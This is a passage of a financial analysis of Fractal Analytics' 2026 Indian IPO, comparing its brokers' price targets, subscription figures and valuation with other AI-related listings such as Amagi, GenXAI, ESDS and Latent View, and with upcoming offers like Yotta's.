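| PL Capital | February | Buy | 1,260 | No |
| Morgan Stanley | March | Overweight | 964 | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs | March | Neutral | Not reported | Yes |
| Ambit | July | Sell | 710 | No |
| Kotak | August | Positive | 1,000 | Yes |

The highest and lowest price targets both came from firms outside the offer, so the incentive for brokers connected to an IPO to rate the shares favourably doesn't explain the spread. Goldman Sachs, which had helped to sell the shares, did not recommend buying them.

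Prabhudas Lilladher's *Scaling AI-Led analytics, improving unit economics* (2026), published under PL Capital's full name, valued Fractal at 22 times its expected FY28 EBITDA, counting the company's debt and cash as well as its shares. At ₹1,260 a share, that implies EBITDA of roughly ₹900 crore to ₹1,000 crore. Adjusted EBITDA was about ₹580 crore in FY26, so it would have to grow by 25% to 30% a year. Profit has grown faster than that so far. Adjusted EBITDA rose 35% in April to June, and EBITDA rose 71% in July to September, according to Fractal Analytics' *Fractal delivers its first ever $100 million revenue quarter* (2026).

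Revenue has so far grown more slowly than analysts forecast. PL Capital expected growth of 19.3% a year in dollars, and growth at constant exchange rates has been about half that. Goldman Sachs forecast 20% a year through FY30. A weak rupee and tighter overheads can raise margins for a while, but higher margins can't make up for slow sales growth indefinitely.

Morgan Stanley may have expected nearly the same profit as PL Capital. It cited a multiple of 27 times FY28 earnings, at the top of the range for similar companies. If it used that multiple to set its ₹964 target, it expected FY28 earnings of about ₹36 a share. Applying PL Capital's growth rate to actual FY26 profit gives roughly the same figure. The two brokers would then differ mainly over which multiple to use. Morgan Stanley still rated the shares "overweight" in May, when they were 14% above its target.

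Ambit objected to the business itself, saying that AI was disrupting growth across the industry, that ten clients supplied 53% of revenue, and that 37% of Fractal's exposure was to sectors prone to disruption by generative AI. The top ten clients' share of revenue has since fallen, to 51.8% in April to June from 55.9% a year earlier. But the trouble in technology and telecom is a fair example of what worried Ambit, because problems that Fractal attributed to particular clients took 16 percentage points off growth in its main segment.

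Most analysts were optimistic. In late July, the average rating from six analysts was "buy", and their median target was ₹1,010. Kotak became the fourth of eight to set a target of ₹1,000 or more, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Fractal Analytics Share Price* (2026). On 23 October, the price was within 3% of Ambit's ₹710 target. Targets usually look about a year ahead, so it's too early to tell who is right, and in May a target as low as Ambit's would have looked badly wrong.

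### Was the caution in February justified?

Fractal's profit has grown quickly since the IPO, but its share price has not kept pace. The company earned about ₹219 crore in the twelve months to September 2025, the last period that bidders could see, and about ₹367 crore, or 68% more, in the twelve months to September 2026. Buyers at ₹900 paid 71 times the earlier profit. At the same multiple of the later profit, the shares would now cost about ₹1,500. A price of ₹823 is about 39 times the later profit.

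This gives some support to the bidders who thought ₹900 was too high. They could think so without expecting bad results, if they believed the price already reflected very good ones. The slowdown in constant-currency growth also suggests that doubts about the longer term were reasonable, whether or not AI caused it.

But the May prices suggest that the debut didn't settle how investors value Fractal. At ₹1,120, they were paying about 67 times the past year's profit, nearly the same as in the IPO and far more than in October. Fractal's reported growth hardly changed between May and October, but the price investors would pay fell by about 40%, far more than the 2.67% discount on the first morning.

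## How have other AI-related listings in India fared?

In 2026, Indian companies that present themselves as AI businesses have opened between 20% below their issue price and 76% above it. The best performer by far was ESDS Software Solution, which runs data centres and rents out computing power. Compared with Fractal, ESDS priced its shares much lower relative to its profit, sold fewer of them and listed in a stronger market. The lower price alone accounts for most of the gap between the two companies' opening results. ESDS's success could also mean that Indian investors prefer companies that supply computing power to those that sell AI services, as Fractal does.

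### What counts as an AI listing?

A company can earn money from AI by applying it for clients, selling AI software or renting out the computers that AI runs on. It can also label a fairly ordinary business as AI. These businesses face different risks. For example, a better AI tool might reduce demand for a services firm's work but increase demand for data centres.

Some investors divide the field more finely. Business Standard's *Gaja Capital's next bet is India's AI stack* (2026) reports that Gopal Jain, whose private equity firm has backed Fractal, calls AI a "five-layer cake". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, popularised the phrase, which he uses for energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications.

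Fractal is an AI applications company, and specifically a services firm, since products bring in only 4% of its revenue. Latent View Analytics, which listed in 2021, does similar work. Amagi Media Labs sells software that helps media companies stream and earn money from their programmes, and Trendlyne describes it as an "AI-enabled cloud platform". Amagi listed 26 days before Fractal, so Fractal can be called India's first AI listing only if companies that use AI inside another product are left out.

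ESDS is mainly an infrastructure company. It rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, and also sells ordinary cloud services and data-centre space to banks, businesses and government bodies. Business Standard's *ESDS Software Solution hits upper circuit, surges 231% above IPO price* (2026) reports that about 27.4% of revenue comes from government, but gives no figure for AI.

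GenXAI Analytics is the best test of the AI label. It has AI in its name and sells a generative AI engine. But its other products handle invoices and calculate sales staff's incentive pay, and it has a long association with Anaplan, which makes business-planning software, according to 5paisa's *GenXAI Analytics Lists at ₹92.80, Down 16.03%* (2026). Much of this is conventional business software.

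### Five debuts compared

The table compares Fractal with these four companies. Amagi's figures come mainly from Angel One, a broker, and ESDS's from Business Standard and Outlook Business. The market values and P/Es are based on the issue price and the number of shares after the IPO.

| | Latent View | Amagi | Fractal | GenXAI | ESDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 23 November 2021 | 21 January 2026 | 16 February 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
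| Main business | Analytics services | Media software | AI and analytics services | Business software and services | Cloud and data centres |
| Offer (₹ crore) | 600 | 1,789 | 2,834 | 55 | 720 |
| Part sold by existing holders | 21% | 54% | 64% | None | None |
| Overall subscription | 326 | 30.2 | 2.66 | 15.9 | 135.9 |
| Institutions | 145 | 33.8 | 4.18 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Non-institutional | 851 | 37.4 | 1.06 | Not reported | 81 on the last morning |
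| Retail | 119 | 9.3 | 1.03 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Issue price | ₹197 | ₹361 | ₹900 | ₹116 | ₹429 |
| Opening price against issue price | +160% | −11.9% | −2.7% | −20% | +76.5% |
| Later price against issue price | More than +50% (early 2023) | −4% (first day) | −19% (23 October) | −16% (first day) | +310% (25 September) |
| Market value (₹ crore) | About 3,900 | About 7,800 | 15,477 | Not reported | About 5,000 |
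| P/E | About 43 | Not reported | About 70 | Not reported | About 42 |

Fractal had the lowest subscription multiple of the five listings, but Amagi and GenXAI, which both drew far more bids per share on offer, fell further on debut.

### Amagi: plenty of bids and a worse opening

Amagi is the most useful comparison for Fractal's bidding. Fractal reserved 75% of its offer for institutions, 15% for non-institutional investors and 10% for retail investors. Amagi appears to have used the same quotas, because weighting its three class multiples by them gives almost exactly its overall multiple of 30.2. The two companies' multiples for each class are therefore directly comparable.

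Relative to the shares reserved for them, institutions bid for eight times as much at Amagi as at Fractal, retail investors for nine times as much, and non-institutional investors for 35 times as much. Amagi's smaller offer explains part of the difference, but its retail bids still totalled about ₹1,670 crore, against ₹299 crore for Fractal. Amagi received 1,164,157 applications, according to 5paisa's *Amagi Media Labs IPO Makes Weak Debut with 12.19% Discount* (2026), nearly eight times Fractal's total.

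Many small investors bid for shares in an AI-enabled software company before bidding closed on 16 January, more than two weeks before the sell-off in technology shares began. The company's shares opened at ₹318 on the National Stock Exchange, 11.9% below the issue price, but recovered to about ₹346.60 later that day.

Just before Amagi listed, Business Today (2026) reported a grey-market premium of ₹2 to ₹3, which implied a flat start rather than the weak one that followed. Amagi also opened slightly worse than any of the 21 listings in the earlier comparison that were subscribed 3 to 50 times, so even 30 times subscription was little protection against a weak start.

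Fractal's bidding opened 19 days after Amagi's debut. Losses on Amagi's shares may have made retail investors warier of the next technology offer, though most of Amagi's applicants probably received no shares and so lost nothing. Amagi's debut was weak even without the February fear of AI.

### GenXAI: the label was not enough

GenXAI raised only ₹54.84 crore and listed on the National Stock Exchange's platform for small companies. The smallest application was 2,400 shares, or ₹278,400, above the ₹200,000 limit for a retail bid in an offer like Fractal's. Investors bid for 15.87 times the shares available, according to JKBFSL's *NSE SME GenXAI Analytics' debut sail begins against a headwind* (2026).

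GenXAI's shares opened at ₹92.80, exactly 20% below the issue price, and soon rose to ₹97.40, where a 5% daily limit stopped them. An opening loss of exactly 20% probably reflects a limit too, so neither price necessarily shows where buyers and sellers would have settled. Even so, GenXAI had a much worse start than Fractal, despite having "AI" in its name.

Offers this small are a poor guide to what large institutions want, because a fund that invests thousands of crores has little use for part of a ₹55 crore offer. They may also become rarer, because on 14 October SEBI proposed tighter profitability requirements for small companies that want to list (VCCircle, *SEBI proposes small-firm IPO overhaul, expands role for institutional investors*, 2026).

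### ESDS: from ₹429 to ₹1,757

ESDS listed on 4 September, after bidding closed on 1 September. Business Standard gives 4 September as the first day of trading, and Moneycontrol Hindi's *ESDS Software Solution* (2026) reported on the debut that afternoon. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Stock in News* (2026), published on 3 November, wrongly said ESDS had listed "last month".

The two reported subscription multiples, 135.88 and 142.88, are easier to reconcile. They differ by 5.15%, as do the two ends of the price band, ₹408 and ₹429. Both multiples therefore seem to be based on the same bids, with the number of shares on offer calculated at opposite ends of the band. The same difference in method produced Fractal's two multiples, 2.66 and 2.81.

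Most of the bids for ESDS came late, as they had for Fractal. The offer was 7.49 times subscribed on the second day, according to Free Press Journal's *ESDS Software Solution IPO Day 2, Issue Booked 7.49 Times* (2026), and a little over 28 times on the last morning, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *ESDS Software IPO* (2026). About four-fifths of the bids arrived in the remaining hours. Non-institutional investors led the early bidding and had already bid for 81 times their quota on the last morning, whereas at Fractal they filled theirs only in the last two hours.

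Investors outside the anchor round bid about ₹72,000 crore for ESDS shares, 16 times what they bid for Fractal's, although the offer was only a quarter of the size. That figure overstates real demand because institutions had even more reason to inflate their bids than at Fractal, and the grey-market premium was 58% to 78%, which attracts people who plan to sell on the first day.

ESDS Software's shares opened at ₹757 on the National Stock Exchange and rose to ₹908.40, the exchange's 20% limit for the day. By 9 September they were at ₹1,418.50, 231% above the issue price, and later that month they reached ₹1,864.35, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *ESDS Software Share Price* (2026).

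ESDS Software Solution's shares fell by the 5% daily limit to ₹1,757.65 on 25 September, after the company reported higher revenue but lower profit than in the previous quarter, according to Business Standard's *ESDS Software Solution slumps after Q1 numbers* (2026). They rose by the daily limit on 3 November, after the next results. Fractal's shares jumped about 13% the following day, also after results.

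### Did investors prefer infrastructure to services?

Investors have a sensible reason to prefer infrastructure. If companies use more AI, they will need more computing power, whichever tools turn out best and whoever installs them. Fractal, by contrast, has to show that its analysts won't lose work to those tools.

The opening prices are weaker evidence of such a preference than they look. ESDS sold its shares at about 42 times its latest annual profit, while Fractal charged about 70 times. When trading opened, buyers paid about 73 times profit for ESDS and 68 times for Fractal, so they valued each rupee of the two companies' profits nearly equally. If ESDS had also charged 70 times, its issue price would have been about ₹722, and its ₹757 opening price would have been a gain of only 5%.

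This comparison uses each company's last full financial year before listing, which ended five months before ESDS listed and more than ten months before Fractal did. Fractal's older figures hardly affect the comparison, since its profit for the twelve months to September 2025 was almost the same as for FY25.

ESDS's price after the first morning is harder to explain this way. By 25 September the shares had more than doubled from their opening price, valuing the company at about ₹20,600 crore. That was more than Fractal was worth at its IPO, although ESDS earned ₹121 crore in FY26 and Fractal earned ₹287 crore. ESDS traded at about 170 times profit, compared with about 45 times for Fractal on Zerodha's figures from the autumn.

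Investors in ESDS seem to have expected very fast growth. The broker Choice Institutional Equities set a price target of ₹1,550, or 18 times the EBITDA it expected in FY28, according to Business Today's *ESDS Software stock surges 10% to fresh high* (2026). Ignoring debt and cash, that target implies FY28 EBITDA of about ₹1,000 crore, roughly twice ESDS's entire sales in FY26. The share price passed the target within about two weeks.

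PL Capital had valued Fractal at 22 times FY28 EBITDA, a higher multiple than Choice gave ESDS. So these two brokers justified ESDS's high price by forecasting a very large rise in profit, not by assigning a premium to infrastructure as such.

EBITDA also makes a data-centre company look more profitable because it leaves out depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete. That cost is much larger for a business that buys GPUs than for one that mainly employs people, so two companies with the same EBITDA could have very different net profits. ESDS planned to spend ₹576 crore of its ₹720 crore IPO proceeds on cloud equipment and data-centre infrastructure.

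ESDS's existing business was also more profitable, with a net profit of about 26% of sales in FY26, compared with 8% for Fractal in FY25. ESDS also seems to have passed the regulator's profit test, which Fractal had not met. Anchor investors took exactly 30% of the ESDS offer, which is the maximum when half the shares are set aside for institutions, as they are under the standard rules for companies that pass. It is therefore hard to tell from the bidding whether investors were drawn to ESDS by its profit margin or its GPUs.

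### Could size or timing explain the gap?

A small offer makes a high subscription multiple easier to reach and can leave buyers competing for few shares once trading begins. Outside the anchor round, ESDS sold about ₹504 crore of shares at the issue price, against about ₹1,590 crore for Fractal. Because anchor investors and most earlier shareholders could not sell, a few determined buyers could move ESDS's price a long way.

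But small offers don't reliably produce gains. GenXAI's offer was one-thirteenth the size of ESDS's, and its shares opened 20% below the issue price. Across the market in 2026, small IPOs gained an average of 17% and offers of Fractal's size gained 13%. That four-point difference is much smaller than the 79-point gap between ESDS and Fractal at the open.

Timing is harder to rule out. The services and software companies that debuted in 2026 listed between January and June, while ESDS listed in September. The year's first 18 main-board IPOs lost an average of 1.9% at opening, while those from late September to late October gained 15%. That 17-point improvement is about a fifth of the gap between ESDS and Fractal. Timing may have mattered more for technology companies than for the market as a whole, since the February sell-off hit them hardest.

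Sify Infinit Spaces, another data-centre operator, had begun meeting investors about a ₹3,700 crore offer in mid-March at a valuation of up to $4.2 billion, according to ThePrint's *Sify Infinit to seek $4.2 billion valuation in India IPO* (2026). Venture Intelligence's *Data center operator Sify Infinit puts Rs.3700-Cr IPO on hold* reports that the company paused the plan until market conditions improved.

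Sify Infinit paused its IPO despite operating 14 data centres, so owning infrastructure did not guarantee a successful offering that spring. Its planned offer was five times the size of ESDS's, and its valuation was about two and a half times Fractal's. The company never took public bids, so the pause could reflect investors' doubts about the price, the general market mood or the company's own caution.

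The issue price best explains ESDS's first-morning gain. The stock's later rise suggests strong investor demand for AI infrastructure, but that evidence comes from one small company over about three weeks.

### What do Latent View and Hong Kong add?

Latent View's debut in November 2021 shows that Indian investors can be eager to buy shares in an analytics services company. Like Fractal, Latent View mostly sold data analysis to large American companies. Investors bid for 326 times the shares on offer, and the stock opened 160% above its issue price.

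Latent View went public in very different conditions. It priced its shares at about 43 times its yearly profit, close to ESDS's multiple, and raised about a fifth as much as Fractal. India's market for new technology shares was also booming, and this was a year before ChatGPT's release gave investors a reason to worry about what AI might do to analysts' jobs.

Latent View's shares rose above ₹700 soon after listing but had lost more than half that value by early 2023. Investors who had bought at the issue price were still well ahead, but many who bought in the first weeks had large losses. Investors who buy ESDS at ₹1,700 or more are taking a similar risk.

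Two Chinese AI model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu closed its first day about 13% up, and MiniMax's price more than doubled. Better models threaten services firms, but Zhipu and MiniMax sell those models, and none of the Indian companies compared here is mainly a model developer. The contrast is therefore better evidence about the type of company than about Indian and Hong Kong investors.

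### The IPO market after February

Indian companies raised a record ₹1.9 trillion in FY26, but most of that money came in before the February sell-off. The financial year ended on 31 March, only six weeks after Fractal's debut, so the total is a poor measure of investors' mood after the listing. Grant Thornton Bharat's finding that investors had become more selective fits the 2026 debuts better.

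Companies kept preparing to list despite weak sentiment. The March Reuters report that cited Fractal's poor debut also said the electronics manufacturer Zetwerk planned to raise up to $550 million at a valuation of about $4 billion, up from $3.1 billion in late 2024. Dharmesh Kant of the brokerage Cholamandalam Securities called the market "subdued" but thought investors would still back a good company at the right valuation.

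The market had recovered by September. Six companies listed on 17 September, and four opened above their issue price, one at it and one below it, according to Business Today's *6 IPO listings today* (2026). Business Today's *IPO rush continues* (2026) reported that another six, including the property consultancy Anarock, filed draft offer documents around the start of October. If Fractal's debut discouraged companies from going public, the effect was short-lived.

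Gaja Capital, Jain's private equity firm, reduced the size of its own IPO in August, according to VCCircle's *PE firm Gaja Capital trims IPO, targets $236 mn valuation* (2026). Gaja backed Fractal, but the value of a fund manager's shares depends on its whole portfolio and its fees, so the cut is weak evidence about demand for AI listings.

### Which AI companies are next?

Most AI-related companies known to be preparing IPOs sell computing power or hardware. Yotta Data Services, which runs data centres and rents out Nvidia chips, aims to list between January and March 2027 and raise up to $1.5 billion, according to VCCircle's *Yotta targets Jan-March 2027 IPO* (2026). It wants the money to repay debt, buy GPUs and expand cloud services that keep data inside India. Its chief executive, Sunil Gupta, expects the IPO to be smaller than first planned because private investors have already supplied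 much of the money.

Yotta raised $150 million privately at a valuation of about ₹37,000 crore, more than twice Fractal's value at its IPO. Between 75% and 80% of its clients are outside India, an unusually high share for an Indian data-centre company, so its prospects depend heavily on global demand for GPUs.

Meganet Technologies Global, which makes servers for AI and other heavy computing, filed for a ₹740 crore offer on 16 November. The offer is almost the same size as ESDS's, but existing shareholders would receive ₹600 crore and the company only ₹140 crore, according to VCCircle's *AI infrastructure provider Meganet files for $78.6 mn IPO* (2026). Yotta is one of Meganet's customers, so the two offers share some of the same risk. If Yotta buys fewer GPUs, Meganet could sell fewer servers.

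Transline Technologies, which works in AI surveillance and biometric identification, also plans to list. Business Today's *AI push puts tech companies in IPO spotlight* (2026) groups it with Fractal in an "emerging AI-linked IPO pipeline". Like Fractal, Transline applies AI to particular tasks, which makes it a closer comparison than the data-centre companies, but it sells to a different market.

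Younger AI companies could follow, but Prayank Swaroop of the venture capital firm Accel thinks they will first have to prove they can sustain growth and profitability, according to Business Standard's *Indian startups listing younger, AI firms could follow* (2026). That may take a while, as Fractal had been in business for nearly 26 years when it listed and still failed the regulator's profit test.

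AI listings could add $50 billion to $100 billion to the value of India's stock market within two to five years, according to a report described in IANS's *India's AI boom could add up to $100 billion in market value* (2026). That would take between 36 and 72 companies the size of Fractal, which was worth about $1.4 billion in the autumn. A few large data-centre companies could reach that total sooner, but the only infrastructure company among the five debuts raised ₹720 crore. Yotta's offer would test whether investors want AI infrastructure on a much larger scale.
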